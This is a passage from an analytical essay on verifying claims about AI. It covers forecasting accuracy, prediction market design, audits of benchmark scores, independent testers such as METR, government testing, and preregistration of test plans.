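| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
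| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch judged the median forecast close on every benchmark except Cybench, where it was 20 points too low. Many forecasters had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because such scores might suggest that their models were dangerous. A forecast of published scores depends on what companies will disclose as well as on what their models can do. OSWorld looks like a second miss, since Epoch raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its review.

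The forecasters did worse on revenue, predicting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would bring in a combined $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. When forecasters gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, it did so only 58% of the time.

These forecasters followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. That may be why they predicted benchmark results so well in a period when, by Todd's scoring, most forecasters underestimated progress.

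OpenAI's unverified o3 score improved forecasters' predictions of FrontierMath results. Their median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. They overreacted slightly, but ignoring the score until Epoch could retest it would have left them further off.

### Forecasts in five minutes

AI systems can now make these forecasts themselves. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still led in late 2025 on ForecastBench, a running test of predictions about real events. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, as it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

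Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. But Metaculus gets a similar result from a contest in which ten professionals and the best bots answer the same new questions. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts their lead at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), though four of the ten still beat every individual bot.

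AI has made forecasts much cheaper and faster. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) asked one system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a 7% chance after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. A second system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Nobody will know for years whether they were right. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

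At $8 each, forecasts for 1,000 AI claims would cost $8,000, and each could be made on the day the claim appears. They would cover even the boring claims that no human forecaster would bother with.

It's less clear that these forecasts would be accurate, because a new claim about an AI model has no market price for AI systems to copy. ForecastBench's market questions give them the current price on a betting site. Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster on the site, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price it was shown.

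AI progress also seems to be unusually hard to forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in early summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander writes that these forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

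Until recently, machines did badly in the closest tests of whether they can predict the result of a check. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three automated systems SCORE tried couldn't tell replicable claims from the rest. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a contest for newer systems. None of the ten teams in the first round beat the score for answering 50% every time, according to the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. Nearly all the entries in the second round did. On another measure, the chance that a system rates a claim that replicated above one that didn't, the median score rose from 53% to 66%, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. Guessing gives 50%.

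### Claims that nobody tests

A prediction market can't pay out until someone answers its question. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* notes that one event can rarely settle a scientific hypothesis, because scientists reach agreement gradually. It suggests betting on the outcome of a particular experiment, with the method of judging agreed in advance. This works for o3 and FrontierMath, but it wouldn't have worked for Toner-Rodgers's paper, because nobody outside knew which company to ask for the data.

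Even when a test is possible, the price mixes up two questions. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of passing a test, but there is only a 30% chance that anyone will run one before the deadline. A contract that pays if a test confirms the claim is then worth

0.3 × 0.8 × $1 = $0.24

and a reader could easily take 24 cents as a sign that traders think the claim is false. The sponsor can avoid this by refunding everyone if no test takes place. The price should then be 80 cents.

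But a refund brings back the bias that comes from checking an unrepresentative sample of claims. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 90% were true, but only half of the checked claims were. A refundable contract on a typical claim would therefore trade at about 50 cents, which is a correct forecast for the claims that get checked but much too low for the rest.

A funder can remove the bias by choosing claims at random and paying for the tests. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, describe how to keep traders interested in every claim when the funder can afford to test only a few. If each claim has a 5% chance of selection, a contract on a selected claim pays 1/0.05 = 20 times the normal amount, and contracts on the others pay nothing. A contract with an 80% chance of passing is still worth

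0.05 × 0.8 × $20 = $0.80

so the price can still be read as a probability. The drawback is that a trader who is always right will lose 95% of her bets, and many people would rather not play.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used market prices to help choose which of 41 studies to repeat. They promised to repeat the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two of the other 17 at random, with payoffs on those two scaled up to offset their lower chance of being chosen. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. The prices were therefore still informative when traders knew that prices would help decide which studies were repeated.

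For AI, random selection suits claims that are cheap to check, such as benchmark scores, and it would also give researchers the random sample they need to estimate how many AI claims are false. No funder will choose $1.9 million laboratory trials at random, but a prediction market could still run on a trial that already has funding.

Liu and colleagues also scored forecasts without any test. They worked out a stand-in answer from everyone's forecasts, estimated how often it was wrong, and corrected for those errors. Say the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. A forecaster's corrected penalty is

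(0.8 × penalty if the stand-in is right − 0.2 × penalty if it is wrong) / 0.6

where the ordinary penalty is the squared error. Someone who gives a true claim a 90% chance should get a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01. The corrected penalty is −0.26 when the stand-in answer is "true" and 1.08 when it is "false", and over many questions these average out to 0.01. The researchers used the method to award monthly prizes, because the real replications took a year and they feared that people would lose interest.

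Because the stand-in comes from the crowd, the method will reward forecasters for a mistake that nearly all of them share, as they did about AI and the Millennium Problems. It can keep people forecasting while they wait for a test, but they still need the test to find out whether they were right.

### Conditional questions

A refundable contract is a bet on a conditional question, such as whether a claim will pass if someone tests it. Governments also have conditional questions, such as whether a new rule would reduce fraud. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year before his November 2026 post and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the AI forecasters were still behind the best humans.

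Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what effect a government's rule would have. Governments are more likely to pass a fraud rule when fraud is already rising, so a market could correctly predict more fraud in countries with the rule even if the rule works. To study the difference between conditional forecasts and causal effects, the institute is having AI systems forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a real country.

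### Thin trading, disputed wording and insiders

In the first round of SCORE's markets, 218 active traders made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or about six per claim. Holzmeister and colleagues' market had more than 100 per claim. With only six trades, one careless person can set the final price. SCORE's markets still did well overall, so prices can be useful even when there are few trades, and AI forecasters could now supply many of the missing ones. Sponsors also don't need to insist on specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate on 38 questions.

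Resolution criteria, the written rules that decide who gets paid, cause more trouble. Alexander complains that prediction markets are constantly "gaming resolution criteria". A contract on whether GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam would have been unworkable unless it named the comparison group, because the model's percentile depended heavily on it.

A carefully worded question can still fail if the test it relies on changes or turns out to be faulty. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecasting year. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks, which left a forecasting question about it without an answer. A contract on whether any model would pass 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 would have paid No because the top score was 40.7%, although the best model may have solved as many as 71% of the problems that had correct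 answers.

A forecasting question can also resolve based on something other than what readers care about. The forecasters in Epoch's review gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' biological and chemical risk rating to "high". OpenAI did so in 2025, and Epoch counted this as a miss. But OpenAI had first applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution, so the miss doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong about the danger.

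Employees of AI companies know things that other traders don't. Someone at OpenAI who knew in early 2025 that the public o3 would be a different model from the preview could easily have profited by betting against a 20% score. Such a bet would have helped people who only read the price, because it would have revealed the problem before April. But the risk of betting against insiders gives other traders a reason to stay away. The sponsor's program reduces this problem because it keeps offering a price however many traders leave, and the sponsor covers the insider's winnings up to the fixed limit.

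It is more worrying when insiders can influence the result. A company decides when to release a model and which version outsiders get, so an employee could bet on a deadline and then help to miss it. A company could also buy its own contracts to make a claim look credible. With *b* at $1,000, pushing the price from 50 to 90 cents costs

$1,000 × ln 5 ≈ $1,609

which is cheap advertising. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back down, but only if they have good reason to doubt the claim, and early on they may know very little about it. A sponsor can ban the company and its staff from trading, publish large trades, and raise *b* so that moving the price costs more. With *b* at $100,000, the same push would cost about $161,000, and the sponsor would have to be willing to lose up to $69,000 on the question.

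## Audits, independent testers and commitments made in advance

Even with prediction markets, people have to check claims. Some grade old forecasts, which helps readers decide whom to believe next time but comes too late to correct the original belief. Others test new models before or soon after release, which shortens the verification lag.

### Grading old forecasts

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which its team grades in the following edition. Of the 69 forecasts graded so far, made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The team grades its own work, but it never edits the original wording and prints a reason for every verdict.

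Graders have the most room to be generous with the partial hits. Counting all 13 as successes would raise the score from 48% to 67%. Of the ten forecasts made in 2025, two were hits and five were partial hits, so their score could be anything from 20% to 70%, depending on how the partial hits are counted.

It is also hard to say whether 48% is good. On the strict count, someone who bet against every forecast would have been right 52% of the time. The team replies that it mostly predicts unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. That's fair, but the published record doesn't include probabilities showing how unlikely each event seemed beforehand.

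Many of the forecasts graded as misses were only early. In 2023 the team predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. A year later the team graded this as a miss, but the prediction then came true. Grading each forecast again after three years would separate the early ones from the wrong ones.

AI Forecast Ledger, the site that tracks famous predictions, still listed one hit and four misses on 4 September 2026. The verdict on one of the misses depends heavily on the grading rule. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a good reason to reject Hinton's advice, but it doesn't show whether the software could read scans better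 than a radiologist.

### Why ledgers and panels disagree

Readers of AI Forecast Ledger could conclude that people expect too much of AI, but Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people expect too little. Both conclusions can be right because they are based on different forecasters.

Suppose 1,000 people guess when AI will pass a certain test. Fifty say 2025, 150 say 2027 and 800 say 2030 or later. Newspapers quote the 50 because their forecast is the most exciting. If AI passes the test in 2027, a list of famous predictions will contain 50 forecasts that were two years too early, while a survey of all 1,000 people will show that the typical forecast was at least three years too late.

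AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI", most of which say that something dramatic will happen. The site rarely includes people who wrongly said it wouldn't happen. Its one hit is the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which he had bet on against his colleague Paul Christiano. The site has no separate entry for Christiano's side of the bet, which would have counted as a miss for underestimating AI progress.

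### How to draw a fair sample

Auditors who want to know how often claims about AI are false need a selection method they can't influence. They could start with every model announcement and technical report that ten named companies published in one quarter, and add papers from the same quarter claiming that AI can't do something. They would then use a written rule to divide each document into separate claims.

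The auditors would publish the full list of claims and then use the numbers from a public lottery to draw 100 of them, so that nobody could predict the selection. The graders would ideally not see which company had made each claim.

Suppose the graders manage to check 85 of the 100 and find that 17 are false. That is 20% of the claims they checked, but the other 15 might all be true or all be false. The share of false claims in the sample is therefore somewhere between

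17 / 100 = 17%

and

(17 + 15) / 100 = 32%

Chance adds roughly eight points of uncertainty in either direction. The range is wide, but nobody currently has a better estimate.

### Do companies report their scores accurately?

For one benchmark, Epoch has already done a small audit of this kind. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's score with its own. For each model it calculated

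*z* = (developer's score − Epoch's score) / standard error of Epoch's score

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be statistically significant.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 0.25 |
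| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −1.00 |

None of the differences is close to significant. But the standard errors are between 2 and 3.2 points, so a developer could have added about four points to its score, or six for Opus 4.1, without making the difference significant. The average of all eight differences is more informative. The developers' scores were on average 0.7 points higher than Epoch's, with a margin of error of about two points if the errors are independent. Widespread inflation of GPQA scores by more than three points is therefore unlikely.

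The comparison covers only one model per developer and one benchmark. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used another tester's result that Mistral had endorsed. Anyone can rerun GPQA, which gives companies a good reason to report their scores accurately. They had less reason to do so for FrontierMath, because most of its problems are secret.

Epoch's comparison shows only that companies reported their test results accurately, and an accurate score can still support a misleading announcement. Stanford HAI uses GPQA as its main example of a respected benchmark that companies cite for inflated claims about "reasoning". It advises policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match.

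### Testers with early access

Outside testers can publish results on the day of release if they get the model beforehand. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three are about Chinese models that anyone can download. METR's reports on o3 and GPT-5 came out on the days OpenAI released those models. METR mainly tests how well models carry out tasks on their own, so its o3 report didn't settle the FrontierMath score.

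METR got much deeper access in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and see confidential information about how staff used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the public report. Some earlier agreements had given them that right. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, for example, it cut some extracts from the model's reasoning and other details after OpenAI's review. Sato of METR wrote that the cuts didn't affect its conclusions.

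The companies could still decide which of their own secrets METR published. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't especially relevant, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. The most serious weakness is that companies could leave the exercise without anyone announcing it. If those with bad results tend to leave, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is, even if everything in them is true.

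METR does publish disagreements. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". But METR agreed with the conclusion, because newer evidence, including METR's own tests, had shown that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

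METR relies on donations, including money from the British government's AISI, and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but the companies give it extensive free use of their models.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes it as a think tank that also plans some pilot audits (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). It does little model testing itself. Its donors include foundations and some current and former employees of AI companies, and no donor provides most of the money. Five AI companies have offered it free use of their models.

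AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written with co-authors from METR, Epoch and many other organizations, proposes four levels of audit. Higher levels give readers more confidence in the findings. The audits would cover whole companies, including their security and internal-only models, which goes well beyond checking capability claims.

### Government testers

The British and American governments also test models before release, but this testing depends on companies' cooperation and on politics. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) cites a report that the Trump administration had asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI new models before release, but had since dropped the request.

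The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), companies may give the centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards, so that it can measure abilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Tom's Hardware reported that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by the time of the May agreements.

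Outsiders can learn little from this work. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff had also been told to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026), which raised doubts about their independence. The administration finalized a separate set of voluntary hacking tests in August but hadn't published them as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secret tests may help officials decide sooner, but they don't shorten the verification lag for anyone else.

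### Committing before the result is known

Some of the easiest remedies require no new institution. Researchers can register a test plan by posting it on a dated public website before they run the test. If OpenAI had registered a plan to compare GPT-4 with first-time bar exam candidates, it would have had to report roughly the 62nd percentile or explain why it had switched to another group.

Gringras and Salahshoor registered the plan for their audit of outdated models in academic papers. The plan included a guess about test dates that made the median gap about three times as large as in papers that gave their dates. Registration doesn't make a plan good, but readers can be confident that the two researchers didn't choose the guess because it gave the larger number.

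A sealed prediction is useful when publishing the details would be dangerous. Amodei gave the public only an outline of the evidence behind his 2023 warning about biological attacks. He could have written down which missing steps he expected AI to supply and how well novices would do. He could then have left the document with an auditor or published its hash, as Anthropic later did with software flaws. An auditor could have compared the prediction with the evidence in July 2026, at the end of the two to three years he had given. Somebody would still have had to run the laboratory trial, but neither Amodei nor his critics could have changed what the prediction meant.

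Benchmark designers can hold back some questions and answers from the company they are testing. When OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score, Epoch was still preparing its 50 held-back problems. If those problems had been ready and Epoch had been able to run the model, a score of 25% on the other problems and 3% on the held-back ones would have been strong evidence of memorization. A small leak would have been harder to detect, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points. Testing on the held-back problems also couldn't have shown that OpenAI would release a different model in April.

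A reporting checklist would have helped with that. VERSIO-AI, which Gringras and Salahshoor designed for academic papers, has 13 items about which model researchers tested and how they set it up. A company could use it too. To complete it, OpenAI would have had to name the exact version of o3 behind its December chart and say how much computing each score required. Readers could then have seen in April that the product was a different model that used less computing.

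Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine downgrades to the test settings, such as an older model version, no tools and no reasoning mode, could cut the share of problems a model solves on a programming benchmark from 80.8% to 9.9%. This is only an illustration, because they measured just three of the nine steps on that benchmark and estimated the rest. Of the 3,052 papers whose full text they could examine, only 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied.

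Even perfect reporting can't always prevent misunderstanding. METR put "Early-2025 AI" in the title of its study of programmers, but people still treated the result as current a year later.

### Costs, conflicts and old audits

Registering a plan or filling in a checklist costs almost nothing, and Epoch retested o3 in only days, but the biology trial cost $1.9 million. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. It makes sense to require the cheap measures for every claim and save the expensive ones for claims about serious harm.

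More demand for audits could also make them worse. Brundage worries about "zillions of low-grade audits" from firms that need to meet deadlines and make a profit. He suggests a body that could fine AI auditors or take away their accreditation, like the one the United States set up after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of company accounts. This would help with careless auditors and with those who go easy on a paying client. It wouldn't help METR, which isn't paid by the companies but can still lose access to their models.

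An audit can also be out of date when it appears. If the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, a six-month-old audit describes models that could handle tasks only about a third as long as current ones can:

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

METR repeats its assessments on a schedule instead of waiting for a particular model. It carried out a second round between August and October 2026.

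The last problem is that few people read corrections. Gringras and Salahshoor have built a website where anyone can enter a paper's identifier and see how far behind its models were. That could help a careful writer about to cite the paper, but most people won't look. Companies and journals would probably help more by adding outside results to the original announcement, where later readers will find them. *Nature* did this for A-Lab, but it took almost 26 months.

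### What journals, funders and the law can require

Gringras and Salahshoor want journal editors to enforce their checklist. They also want funders to make grants conditional on it and to pay for access to current models, which would remove one reason for testing old ones. Brundage favors legal protection for auditors who report findings companies dislike, and rules requiring government agencies to buy only audited AI for uses such as health and defence. The Slashdot contributor hcs_$reboot (2026) reports in *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* that AI companies agreed at the White House in September 2026 to voluntary standards that include independent audits.

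None of these proposals requires anyone to recheck a claim a year later. A funder could require this by withholding a small part of each grant until the researchers have rerun their test on a current model and posted the result. This would work for benchmarks but would be far too expensive for most experiments with people.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for makers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, Fortune (2026) reports. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide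 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can use these powers to check whether a company is obeying the Act and to investigate serious risks to the public. It could therefore demand access to a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but an exaggerated bar exam percentile would be unlikely to justify such a demand. The Act also protects trade secrets, so the Commission may reach a conclusion without being able to publish the evidence for it.
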